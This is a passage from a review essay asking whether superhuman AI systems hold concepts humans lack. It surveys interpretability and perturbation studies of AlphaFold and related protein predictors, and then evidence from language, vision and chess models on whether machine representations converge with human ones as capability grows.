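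- **Wrong labels or weak edges.** The team tested sequence-table edges by switching off the earlier feature. This moved the later one more than a matched control did in only 62% of cases. The figure for the pairwise table was 88%.
- **Unknown chemistry.** An edge that looks wrong might reflect a real regularity that biochemists haven't noticed.

Liu and colleagues discuss gaps in the rules and edges that conflict with known chemistry, and say that accepting or rejecting an edge needs further checks. The unsupported edges also look less mysterious in their counts, because about half of them run backwards, from the pairwise table to the sequence table. That direction carries only about 0.2% of the total influence, a figure obtained by subtraction from the shares they report.

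The unsupported edges are still the best place to look for knowledge that only the machine has, because the labels can reveal almost none of it. The language model had to describe every feature in a few existing biological terms, so a concept that no biologist has would get the nearest familiar name or a vague one.

### Has AlphaFold learned an energy function?

Researchers can find familiar chemistry inside these models and still not know whether the models have learned physics. The atoms of a folded protein are usually in or near the arrangement with the lowest free energy. An energy function assigns an energy to any arrangement, so a good one could be used to pick the right structure from a set of candidates.

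Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, argue that AlphaFold 2 has learned something close to an energy function. They gave it a protein's sequence and a candidate structure, but no sequences from the protein's evolutionary relatives. AlphaFold's confidence in its output was a good guide to the candidate's accuracy. In their account, the alignment of related sequences gets AlphaFold to roughly the right region of possible structures, and the learned energy function guides it from there to a precise structure. A 2025 study of the protein LC8 limits this claim to structures close to stable ones.

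*Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (Mehta, 2026) offers more support. This July 2026 preprint is by a single independent researcher, but it is one of the few studies to experiment on AlphaFold 2's own weights, which Mehta ran in OpenFold's code. Mehta weakened the weights in the early blocks, typically to 75% of their strength with slight smoothing. Weakening more blocks one at a time, Mehta tracked which contacts disappeared from the predicted structure of ubiquitin, a small, well-studied protein.

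The contacts disappeared in a consistent order. Mehta tried 192 settings, and 84 of them did enough damage to break all three groups of contacts he was following. In all 84, the contacts around one short helix and a nearby loop broke first. Those in the folding nucleus, the part that holds the fold together, lasted longest in 67 and tied for longest in the other 17. Ubiquitin shows the same order of stability when chemicals unfold it in the laboratory. Random noise of the same size produced broken chains instead.

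Each level of damage produces a separate prediction, and Mehta cautions that the series does not show a protein unfolding over time. The order in which contacts fail reflects how robustly the weights encode them. The region that fails first is also the most blurred in crystal structures, so a network could learn that order from static structures without learning any energies. The result covers a single protein, and Mehta had to cut the alignment to 64 sequences before damaging the weights had much effect.

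Researchers have also tested whether structure predictors capture the route a protein takes to its final shape. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, 2022) compared the intermediate structures of AlphaFold 2 and several other predictors with laboratory data on how proteins fold. The predictors' pathways contained some information about the real ones, but less than a trivial rule based on features such as chain length. In a later study cited by Mehta, Chang and Perez got a more favourable result. When they ran AlphaFold 2 without an alignment or templates, structure appeared in an order consistent with experiments.

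These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a function that is accurate only near stable structures can rank finished candidates well and still contain little information about how an unfolded chain reaches a stable structure.

Proteins with two stable folds are a harder case for Roney and Ovchinnikov's view, because an energy function should recognise both folds. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) generated hundreds of thousands of predictions for such proteins with AlphaFold 2 and 3. The predictions captured fold switching in about 35% of the proteins whose structures were probably in the training data, but in only one of seven outside it. AlphaFold 2's confidence scores also tended to select against the alternative folds. Mehta's study also includes a fold-switching protein,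 the bacterial clock protein KaiB. AlphaFold 2 predicts only one of KaiB's folds, and damaging the weights of five separately trained versions did not lead them to predict the other.

### Changing the chemistry

If a model has learned how atoms attract and repel one another, its predictions should change when someone changes the atoms. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested this on AlphaFold 3 and three models with similar abilities, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. All four predict a protein's shape together with the position of a small molecule bound to it.

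One of their proteins was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged residues help hold it in place. The team replaced all 11 residues whose side chains touch ATP, in three ways. To check what should happen, they ran physics-based simulations in which ATP could move in and out of the binding site.

| Replacement for the 11 residues | Chance that ATP is bound, in simulation | Predictions |
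|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All four models place ATP correctly |
| Glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | All four keep ATP in the same position |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and avoids water | 0% | Two leave ATP inside the site; the other two shift it but still favour the site |
| Residues with dissimilar size and polarity | 0% | All four keep ATP in the original site |

The glycine replacement is a weak test. Masters and colleagues expected it to remove the reasons for binding, but in their simulation ATP still bound much of the time, partly because it can bind to the protein's backbone. The predictions for the other two replacements are much harder to excuse. Eleven phenylalanines should fill the pocket completely, and some of the predictions had overlapping atoms.

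AlphaFold 3 could have memorised CDK2 with ATP, because its training data included that structure. So the team repeated the test on another enzyme, MEK1, bound to an inhibitor in a structure that none of the models had trained on. Three of the four models, including AlphaFold 3, kept the inhibitor in nearly the same position every time. The team also altered the binding sites of 285 complexes from a standard test set. In more than half of the complexes that AlphaFold 3 had originally predicted correctly, it still placed the molecule within 2 ångströms of its real position whichever replacement the team used.

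The models did respond to some changes. In another test, the team replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with one, two or three positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. With three groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 pushed part of the molecule out of the site, while the other two models hardly moved it. The team also added methyl groups to glucose one at a time to block its hydrogen bonds. In their simulation, glucose stayed bound 81% of the time after the first methyl group and 6% after the second. Chai-1 expelled the glucose after the first, which Masters and colleagues count in its favour, but the simulation suggests that this was too early. AlphaFold 3 moved the glucose out gradually and seems to have reacted too late.

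Boltz-1 connects these tests with the transplant experiments, because Lu and colleagues found that it represents and uses charge. A model can therefore have a usable representation of charge and still leave ATP in a pocket that should no longer hold it.

Masters and colleagues suggest a simple reason. Most of these models take an alignment of related proteins as input, and some also use known structures as templates. Changing 11 residues out of about 300 probably doesn't change which relatives a database search finds, so most of the input stays the same and still describes a family of proteins that bind ATP. The models also have to put the molecule somewhere, so only a low confidence score can suggest that it doesn't bind.

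Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, changed far more of each protein. They took 200 proteins whose structures appeared after AlphaFold 3's training cutoff. Half were single chains and half were complexes of several chains, and half of each group had no close relatives in the training data. The team replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and then 70% of the residues, choosing the most damaging substitutions, such as replacing a small water-repelling residue with a large water-attracting one. They concentrated on the middle of the sequence, which more often forms the protein's core.

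They compared each new prediction with AlphaFold 3's prediction for the original sequence, using a similarity score on which 0.5 or more means the same overall fold. With 40% of the residues replaced, single chains on average kept the same predicted fold, as did more than 40% of the complexes. The predicted folds collapsed only when 70% of the residues were replaced. Deleting a tenth of the residues also left most single chains with the same predicted fold. Results were similar for proteins with and without relatives in the training data.

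Feldman and colleagues also tested 15 fold-switching proteins, replacing residues in the regions that experiments had linked to the switch. AlphaFold 3's predictions hardly changed until 40% of the residues were different.

Feldman and colleagues admit that nobody made the mutated proteins in a laboratory, but they consider it very unlikely that 200 proteins would keep their shapes after so much deliberate damage. Most of the heavily mutated chains would probably not fold at all, and a chain that doesn't fold has no single correct structure. AlphaFold 3 learned almost entirely from stable proteins and outputs a structure for any sequence. Its prediction could be a reasonable answer to the narrower question of which stable fold a protein with this sequence and these relatives would have, if it has one. In nature, proteins that share 60% of their residues nearly always have the same fold, because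 evolution removes the changes that would ruin it.

AlphaFold 3's ranking score, which combines several measures of confidence, could warn users that a protein won't fold, but it fell only slowly as more residues were replaced. It averaged 0.73 with 5% of the residues replaced and 0.62 with 20%, and researchers commonly treat anything above 0.6 as high confidence. The score is most of the information biologists get from AlphaFold about when to trust a prediction, so the communication gap here makes predictions harder to check. A biologist who wants to know whether a set of mutations will stop a protein from folding could get a high-confidence structure of the intact protein.

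ESMFold's predictions changed much sooner. With 40% of the residues replaced in one protein, AlphaFold 3's new prediction scored 0.753 for similarity to its original prediction, and ESMFold's scored 0.293. ESMFold uses no alignment, so this supports the idea that AlphaFold's alignment hides the effect of mutations. Feldman and colleagues list three other possible causes: the design of the network, the lack of damaged proteins in the training data, and a tendency to return to the nearest familiar structure unless the changes are very large. They also point out that ESMFold's greater sensitivity doesn't mean its predictions for the mutants are correct, because it may do badly on sequences that look unlike anything in nature.

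### Predicting a fold and explaining folding

Biologists use "the protein folding problem" for at least two problems, so they can disagree about whether AlphaFold solved it. One is to predict a protein's final shape from its amino acid sequence. Another is to explain how the chain folds into that shape, why it does so quickly, and why it sometimes fails.

In the 1960s, the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein can't find its folded shape by trying every possible arrangement. If each residue in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have 3^100 possible arrangements, or about 5 × 10^47. Trying them all at ten trillion a second would take about 10^27 years, yet many proteins fold in less than a second. To explain folding, biologists have to show how the chain avoids this search, for instance by working out which parts form first and how they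 guide the rest.

AlphaFold avoids the search partly by comparing the protein's sequence with those of its relatives in other organisms, which a protein folding in a cell can't do. Its structure module also starts with every residue at the same point, which is physically impossible. AlphaFold's final structure can be accurate even if its intermediate steps don't resemble folding.

John Moult, who co-founded the CASP contest, said after AlphaFold's success in 2020 that the problem was in some sense solved. This is close to true for the shapes of single, stable proteins, which are what the contest set out to measure. Feldman and colleagues also credit AlphaFold 2 with near-experimental accuracy on a large share of proteins, but say the ability to predict how arbitrary proteins will fold is incomplete. Outeiral and colleagues conclude that better structure prediction has not yet improved our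 understanding of the folding process.

Each answer is right about its own problem, so biologists' remaining ignorance about how proteins fold isn't necessarily a communication gap. A full explanation of folding may lie outside both circles in the H and M diagram, in which case AlphaFold doesn't have it either.

### Hidden knowledge or familiar chemistry?

The studies of internals and the tests of behaviour mostly examine different systems:

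| Study | AlphaFold itself | Relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | – | ESMFold, OpenFold, Boltz-1 |
| Parsan and colleagues | – | ESM-2 and ESMFold |
| Liu and colleagues | – | ESMFold |
| Mehta | AlphaFold 2's weights | – |
| Roney and Ovchinnikov | AlphaFold 2 | – |
| Outeiral and colleagues | AlphaFold 2 | Several other predictors |
| Chakravarty and colleagues | AlphaFold 2 and 3 | – |
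| Masters and colleagues | AlphaFold 3 | RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1, Boltz-1 |
| Feldman and colleagues | AlphaFold 3, and AlphaFold 2 for confidence scores | ESMFold |

Researchers found the named features in models related to AlphaFold, but most of the failures in AlphaFold itself. OpenFold closely matches AlphaFold 2, so AlphaFold 2 probably also represents charge and distance. Nobody in these studies has read AlphaFold 3's internals.

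AlphaFold may have learned principles of protein structure that biologists don't know. Lu and colleagues hope to extract some of them, and suggest that they could be as valuable as the predictions. Mehta argues that AlphaFold must have learned general patterns of folding, because a system that had only memorised known folds couldn't predict proteins without close relatives. But a protein with an unfamiliar sequence can still have a familiar fold. Feldman and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 tended to be more confident about single chains when their shapes closely matched a structure in its training data, while its confidence was almost unrelated to sequence similarity. The correlation with shape was modest, at 0.39, and higher confidence may be justified if common folds are easier to predict. Still, AlphaFold can do well on many new sequences by recognising folds from its training data.

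The models contain general features that respond by degrees, and researchers can use them to change a prediction in the expected direction. For example, two strands move together when someone gives them opposite charges, which we would not expect from a pure table of stored structures. The memorised fold-switchers, however, fit a view of AlphaFold as an accurate predictor with little in it to translate, like Thompson's chess table.

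The evidence best fits a third possibility, that AlphaFold has learned familiar chemistry in an unfamiliar form, if "chemistry" includes the statistics of evolution. Most of the features researchers have identified already had names, such as charge, burial and contact. Biologists also knew before AlphaFold that residues which change together over evolution often touch. But they can't weigh thousands of these clues at once and turn them into coordinates. AlphaFold's advantage is mostly computing power and new reasoning with old knowledge, under the distinction Schut and colleagues drew for AlphaZero.

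That makes AlphaFold a weak example for Hewitt and colleagues, who cite it as a system likely to widen the communication gap. It predicts structures from sequences far better than any person can, but nobody has yet shown that it uses a concept biologists don't have. There is better evidence that it lacks concepts people have, since a chemistry student can see that a pocket full of phenylalanine has no room for ATP.

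The evidence against hidden knowledge is weak, though, because none of these methods could easily have found it. Lu and colleagues tested two concepts they had chosen in advance, Parsan and colleagues compared features with an existing database, and Liu and colleagues had a language model name everything in ordinary biological terms. A better search would start from the edges in ESMFold's circuit that contradict known chemistry and keep those that pass the switching-off test. Researchers could then look for a mutation where such an edge leads ESMFold to predict a different structure from the one biochemists expect, and make the protein to see which is right. If ESMFold were right often enough, biologists could learn something new from it.

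## Do machine concepts move away from human ones as capability grows?

Testing whether superhuman machines widen the communication gap requires comparing a series of increasingly capable systems with people, using the same measure throughout, because a single system can't show a trend. Researchers have done this mainly for language and vision models, and to a lesser extent for chess programs.

### Three possible curves

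Automatic convergence predicts that the distance between machine concepts and human ones falls steadily as capability grows. Its best-known scientific support is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. They conjecture that learners observing the same world through different signals, such as images or text, end up with similar representations of it, and people are among those learners.

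The line could instead rise from the start, if each gain in capability came from patterns that people don't use.

The gap between machine and human concepts could also narrow before it widens. Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, conjectured this, as Evan Hubinger reported in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019). Very simple models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to understand. Larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused versions instead. Olah found that still more powerful models have clearer concepts. For example, he considered the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than its predecessor AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue up to about human level, after which models would move on to concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien".

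In the comments, Olah called the post a fairly accurate account of his views. When a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero belonged on the curve, he said he could only speculate. He thought it must have abstractions that Go players lack, but hoped people could understand them with effort. Past the peak, he expected useful abstractions to take more and more effort to learn. On this view, the gap widens gradually, with no sudden point at which people stop understanding.

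Daniel Filan, another commenter, thought the evidence from image classifiers was weak. The classifiers' concepts look close to human ones, but nobody knew in detail how the networks build them. When researchers generate an image to activate a single unit as strongly as possible, the result can be unrecognizable. Filan also pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand and still hard to extract, just as neuroscientists can't read people's everyday concepts from the wiring of the brain.

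Hewitt and colleagues come closest to Olah's view, since they expect the gap to widen only once machines overtake people. Up to human level, Olah's curve and steady convergence predict the same thing. Evidence that models below human level are becoming more human-like counts against steady divergence, but it doesn't show whether the gap widens later.

### Adversarial examples as a floor

Hewitt and colleagues also argue that adversarial examples will persist, and this argument applies at every level of capability. If they are right, the distance between machine and human concepts never falls to zero, so full automatic convergence does not occur.

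They assert this without testing it, though the attacks that still beat KataGo after its defensive training give the claim some support. But a gap can last without widening, as it would if the chatbots of 2030 had as many baffling failures as those of 2025.

To learn how the gap changes with capability, researchers would have to measure how hard such failures are to find in increasingly capable models. By that measure, the gap in Go narrowed slightly, because the defences made KataGo harder to beat when it searched a lot.

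### Measuring similarity between representations

Researchers compare two networks by how each one relates the same inputs to one another, because the individual numbers the networks use to represent an input don't correspond. The twelfth number in one has nothing to do with the twelfth in the other. Researchers can compare all the distances between inputs, or only each input's nearest neighbours. Suppose one network places photos of a viola, a cello, a guitar, a banjo and a harp closest to a photo of a violin, and three of those photos are also among the other network's closest five. The overlap for the violin is 3 out of 5, and averaging the overlap over many photos gives a similarity score for the two networks.

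Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that making networks wider or deeper can inflate such scores even if the networks share nothing more than before. For instance, a deeper network has more layers to compare, so a score based on the best match between layers is more likely to be high. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling how inputs are paired between the two networks. Shuffling destroys any real correspondence, so the scores computed afterward show how much similarity to expect by chance.

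After the correction, most of the apparent convergence on global measures disappeared. There was still agreement on nearest neighbours, even between vision and language models, but not on the distances to those neighbours. For example, two networks may both place the viola next to the violin, but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods.

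Other critics dispute what even this shows. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the global and local measures differ in both scale and what they compare, so the contrast is hard to interpret. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), four studies using different criteria reached conflicting conclusions about the same models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that the apparent convergence may partly be chance correlations, which become more numerous as models grow. That objection applies to uncorrected scores but is weaker against the neighbourhood result, because Gröger and colleagues designed their correction to remove chance agreement.

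*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align, but objects on philosophical grounds that a "statistical model of reality" is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge on it.

All this evidence, like the partly interchangeable tables of the three protein predictors, is about agreement between machines. Testing whether machines are also getting closer to people requires data from people.

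### Measuring shared errors

Researchers can also compare people and machines by their mistakes. Two systems that use the same concepts should find the same inputs difficult. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), measures this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of inputs on which the person and the model are both right or both wrong. Chance agreement is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Suppose each is right on 80% of images. By chance, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 0.68. If they actually agree on 78%, κ is (0.78 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.31. A κ of 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they get exactly the same images wrong.

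The trouble starts when the model gets better than the person. If the person is still right on 80 images out of 100 and the model on 99, they must disagree on at least 19. This limits how high κ can go:

| Model's accuracy (person: 80%) | Chance agreement | Highest possible agreement | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
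| 95% | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 99% | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.08 |

κ can even fall while a model's errors become more human. In the example with a κ of 0.31, the person had also missed 45% of the images that the model got wrong. Suppose a later model is 99% accurate, and the person had also missed 70% of the images it gets wrong. Its errors are more human-like, but κ is only about 0.05. A graph of κ against capability would show a steep decline and might convince a reader that the machine had become alien.

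### Language models and human judgements

For language models, most of the evidence points to slow and partial convergence. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 openly available models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects, such as a banjo and a car, was more similar to a third. The team used each model's answers to map 128 objects, placing similar ones close together. They then rotated and rescaled this map and a human one, based on 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people, to fit as well as possible, and compared the two.

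Larger models tended to have more human-like maps, with a correlation of 0.45 between size and fit. All the maps had 30 dimensions, so network width can't have inflated the scores in the way Gröger and colleagues describe. But when Studdiford and colleagues considered all the models' features together, the number of parameters had no significant effect of its own. The best predictor of how human-like a model's map was was whether the model had been trained to follow instructions.

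Scale may still matter, because the width of the networks' layers, which tends to grow with the number of parameters, also had an effect in the analysis. But the importance of instruction training suggests that models become more human-like partly because developers train them to deal with people, so the convergence is not entirely automatic.

Among the open models, higher scores on BigBenchHard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, went with more human-like maps, with a correlation of 0.74. But GPT-5.4, the most capable model tested, scored 90.9 and had a less human-like map than several open models with much lower scores. This pattern is consistent with Olah's curve just past its peak, but one model can't establish a turning point.

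*CogGym*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), covers far more kinds of judgement. They gave 50 language models released between April 2024 and April 2026 the same 258 experiments that psychologists had given to people, on topics such as physical reasoning, blame and emotion. For each experiment, they calculated R², the squared correlation between the average human answers and the average model answers.

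Larger and newer models matched people better. The best reached an R² of 0.59 on experiments that used text, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human participants. Over the same period, the models' scores on mathematics, science and coding benchmarks rose much faster than their match with people. Improving problem-solving ability will therefore bring models' concepts close to human ones only slowly.

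Averages also hide differences between kinds of concept. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) reports that larger models came closer to people's ratings of word meanings on most dimensions, but not on emotion or animacy (whether something is alive). Comparisons with human brain activity gave a similar result, and there larger models were no closer on emotion or causality.

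*The Grounding Gap* (2026) measures how well models capture what abstract concepts mean to people. Agreement with people about sensory content rose from 0.321 for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to 0.807 for one with 8 billion. On motor content, which concerns bodily movement, the more capable models were often further from people. Agreement fell from 0.540 to 0.375 between the same two Qwen3 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.119, compared with 0.491 for the company's smallest Gemma model, which is much less powerful.

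The H and M diagram fits these results better than a single line does. A model can become more like people on some concepts while staying the same or becoming less like them on others, so a score averaged over all concepts will mostly reflect which ones the experimenters chose.

### Better prediction and worse reading times

Reading gives a clearer case of divergence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and researchers take −log₂ of that probability to get the word's surprisal. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. People generally read surprising words more slowly, so a model whose probabilities resemble a reader's expectations should predict how long the reader spends on each word.

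In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* (2023), Oh and Schuler tested five GPT-Neo models and eight OPT models on two sets of reading times. Within each family, the better a model was at predicting text, the worse its surprisal predicted reading times. Surprisal from the larger models particularly underestimated how long people spend on names. Oh and Schuler suggest that these models have memorised sequences from their training text and so assign low surprisal to names that human readers find surprising.

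In a second paper from the same year, Oh and Schuler found that the fit was best after about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training and then got worse. So the models' distance from people first fell and then rose, as Olah's curve predicts. Large models are probably already superhuman at next-word prediction, because no reader remembers so much text.

But Oh and Schuler propose a different cause from the one Olah had in mind. A model that has memorised millions of names has more memory than people, not stranger concepts, and anyone can understand why it predicts names better than they do. In Schut and colleagues' terms, this is closer to raw computing power than to new knowledge. Reading times show that a machine's expectations can move away from people's as it improves, but not that its concepts become harder to explain.

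### Vision models and brains

The evidence from vision is more divided. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared vision models with brain scans of people looking at thousands of photographs. They trained a regression to predict the activity at each point in the brain from a model's representation of the photo, then tested it on new photos. Models that classified images better also predicted brain activity better and resembled one another more. In some brain areas that respond to bodies and faces, the typical model reached about 60% of the highest accuracy possible given the noise in the scans.

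Yu and colleagues link all three results to local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which an image differs from its nearest neighbours in a network's representation. Larger networks and more training data lowered this number. With fewer directions of variation in each neighbourhood, two good models may have fewer ways to disagree about it. This could explain why Gröger and colleagues found agreement at the local scale, but neither study tests this explanation.

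*Performance-Optimized Deep Neural Networks Are Evolving into Worse Models of Inferotemporal Visual Cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite trend for the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the primate brain involved in recognising objects. For years, neural networks that classified images more accurately had also predicted the activity of its neurons better. In three experiments, Linsley and colleagues found that this relationship had reversed among recent networks that rival or outperform people at recognising objects. Recordings of which parts of an image the neurons responded to suggested that the networks relied on different visual features from the primates, and that the difference grew with accuracy.

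Here, too, the distance seems to have shrunk until the machines approached human accuracy, and then grown. But Linsley and colleagues reversed the trend with a training method that rewards a network for using the image features people use. The divergence therefore came from how developers trained these networks, much as Michie thought a chess program's intelligibility depended on its design.

The two studies used different brains and different recordings, so they don't directly contradict each other. Another reason for caution is that a regression can make a model look more brain-like than it is. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, demonstrated this problem with 20 vision models and a similar kind of fitting. They first adjusted each model to match millions of human judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out. They then used each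 adjusted model in turn to generate artificial answers in place of the human ones, and compared how well all 20 models predicted them.

The model that had produced the answers should have fit them best every time, but it did so less than 80% of the time, even with millions of answers to learn from. The mistakes favoured some models over others, so adding more data or more models may not correct them. Avitan and Golan used judgements, not brain scans, but Yu and colleagues' regression also reweights each model's features to fit the data. A better fit therefore doesn't prove that a model represents images as the brain does.

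Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, come closest to measuring the separate regions of the H and M diagram. They broke down the representations of each of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions. A dimension might group pictures of animals, or of red things. They then scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models, and asked people to say what its top 64 images had in common.

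People could not interpret 78% of the dimensions least shared among models, compared with 4% of the most shared. Models with more widely shared dimensions were also better at predicting human similarity judgements and activity in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys. This supports one part of the Platonic picture, because the dimensions that models have in common also tend to be ones they share with people.

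The unshared dimensions may be the more important finding for M−H. They contributed as much to a model's representation as the shared ones, so the raters couldn't interpret a large part of what these models use. Experts may still understand some of it. Olah remarked that he had learned far more than he needed to know about distinguishing dog breeds by studying a vision model's features, while an online volunteer shown 64 dogs might not notice the differences between breeds.

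Neither a model's size nor its performance explained how many of its dimensions were widely shared, so the balance between shared and private concepts doesn't seem to depend on capability among these 162 models. This is some evidence against Olah's claim that concepts become clearer as models approach human level, although Mahner and colleagues didn't test that directly.

Size seems to matter more for models that create images. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) tested 25 image generators with 0.14 billion to 20 billion parameters on pictures that break the rules of natural appearance. Larger generators tended to respond to these violations more like people. Among networks that only analyse images, the correlation between size and agreement with people was 0.38 on one test and −0.11 on another, which involved lighting.

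### Do more accurate models make less human errors?

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared the errors people and vision models made on photographs altered by distortions such as blur, noise and low contrast. A blur setting of 5 and a noise setting of 5 aren't equally difficult, so the team grouped the conditions by how far human accuracy fell. They scored each model on κ and on how often it gave the same wrong label as a person when both were wrong, averaged the two scores, and divided the result by the agreement between people.

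They tested convolutional networks and vision transformers, both also used in the Go programs, along with vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. Under mild distortion, the transformers made the least human-like errors, although they were generally more accurate than the convolutional networks on clear images. Under heavy distortion, the transformers' errors were as human-like as those of the vision-language models, and the convolutional networks' errors were the least human-like. No model came close to agreeing with people as much as people agree with one another.

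The κ ceiling could explain part of the result for mild distortion, which looks like evidence that models move away from human vision as they become more accurate. If a transformer beats people on mildly distorted images, its κ can't be high. A convolutional network that fails on heavily blurred images also has a low ceiling, as the 50% row of the table shows. Dividing by the agreement between people doesn't remove this effect, because two people usually have similar accuracy.

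The same-wrong-label score is less affected by this problem, since it uses only images that both the person and the model got wrong. Under mild random noise, the convolutional networks did well on this score and the transformers did not, so the ceiling can't be the full explanation. But the comparison is still mainly between designs. To show a trend with capability, Xu and colleagues would need several models of one design, trained the same way and differing only in scale.

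The vision-language models made relatively human-like errors at both levels of distortion, perhaps because they learn from captions that people wrote. The kind of training data may matter more than accuracy for a company that wants users to be able to anticipate its image-recognition system's errors.

### Choosing the human move in chess

Chess programs allow a cleaner test above human level. Their strength, measured by Elo ratings, ranges from beginner to far beyond the world champion. Websites store hundreds of millions of human games, and for any position in them, researchers can check whether a program would have chosen the human's move.

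In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues measured how often chess programs chose the same move as a human player. Stockfish, with different limits on how far it could look ahead, and versions of Leela Chess Zero of different strengths matched the human's move less than half the time. The team then trained Maia, a network with a design like AlphaZero's, to predict human moves rather than to win. They made nine versions, each trained on games between players at one level from 1100 to 1900 Elo. At best, Maia matched the human's move more than half the time.

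Weakening an engine didn't make it play like a weak person. Versions of Stockfish limited to looking a few moves ahead matched the moves of stronger players more often than those of weaker ones. An engine's distance from human play therefore depends on more than how far its strength exceeds human level. An engine as strong as a club player can make mistakes that no club player would make. Maia-2, a 2024 successor to Maia, uses a single network that takes both players' ratings into account, which lets researchers model human play more consistently across skill levels.

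The Maia projects don't settle which curve is right, because they mostly compare engines with amateurs. To test the claim about superhuman systems, researchers would need to compare the best human players with engines of grandmaster strength and above.

Counting matching moves would have the same problem as κ. Suppose a grandmaster finds the best move in 60% of positions, and each position has only one best move. A perfect engine will match the grandmaster 60% of the time. A weaker engine that shares some of the grandmaster's mistakes might match 70% of the time. The fall from 70% to 60% would show that the stronger engine made fewer human errors, but not that it had gained concepts people lack.

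When several moves are equally good, differences in playing strength can't explain which one an engine chooses. If stronger engines increasingly avoided the moves that grandmasters prefer in such positions, that would be evidence that their tastes or concepts were diverging from human ones. The comparison would need a baseline for how much engines differ from each other, since separate training runs of AlphaZero produced different preferences in a common opening.

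### How little evidence comes from above human level

Most of the language-model studies use tasks on which no model could be superhuman. When researchers ask how similar a banjo is to a car, the human answer is the standard, so a model can at best match it. The model could still be superhuman at something else, such as mathematics, and GPT-5.4 may be superhuman at some tasks. But the experiment would then measure whether skill in one area changes concepts in another, whereas Hewitt and colleagues' argument is about concepts for the task at which the machine is superhuman.

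Wu and colleagues found no sign that models outperforming people on the experiments were less human-like. Only 11 of the 258 experiments allowed this comparison, so it could easily have missed a gradual trend. The results on reading times and primate vision suggest that models start to become less human-like as their performance nears or passes human level, but memorisation may explain the reading-time result, and a change in training reversed the vision result.

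AlphaZero went from random play to superhuman chess during training, but probes for human concepts showed no general move away from those concepts late in training. The rank comparison with grandmasters' games used only the finished network, so it doesn't show whether the difference grew during training.

On this evidence, steady divergence is the least likely of the three curves, at least for concepts in general, because many models below human level have become more like people as they improved. Olah's curve fits the few results from the top of the capability range slightly better than steady convergence does. This preference is weak because it rests on two studies of narrow tasks and one language model that matched people less well than its benchmark scores would suggest.

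Even with a longer series of engines or models, the distance between human and machine concepts would be hard to measure, because human concepts change too. Go professionals have taken up KataGo's openings, and chess players have trained with engines for decades. A researcher who compares today's engines with today's players may find a smaller distance than one who uses games from before players could learn from engines, even if the machines' concepts are moving further away.

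## Can new words and lessons carry machine concepts to people?

The gap between machine and human concepts depends partly on how much people can learn from machines. Hewitt and colleagues propose using new words to teach people machine concepts. So far they have tested the words only on language models, so the evidence about human learners comes from experiments in which explanations or demonstrations conveyed a machine's knowledge to people.

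### Adding a word to a language model

A language model converts each word or piece of a word in its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network works with. Hewitt and colleagues add a word in four steps:

1. They put a new entry in the model's vocabulary and give it an embedding, either random or copied from an existing word.
2. They write prompts that use the new word in an otherwise ordinary sentence. Each prompt comes with a chosen response that shows the concept and a rejected one that doesn't.
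3. They adjust the new embedding to make the model favour the chosen responses, and leave all the model's other weights frozen.
4. They use the word in new prompts.

In symbols, they look for the embedding *E_w* that minimises the average of

L(x, y_c, y_r)

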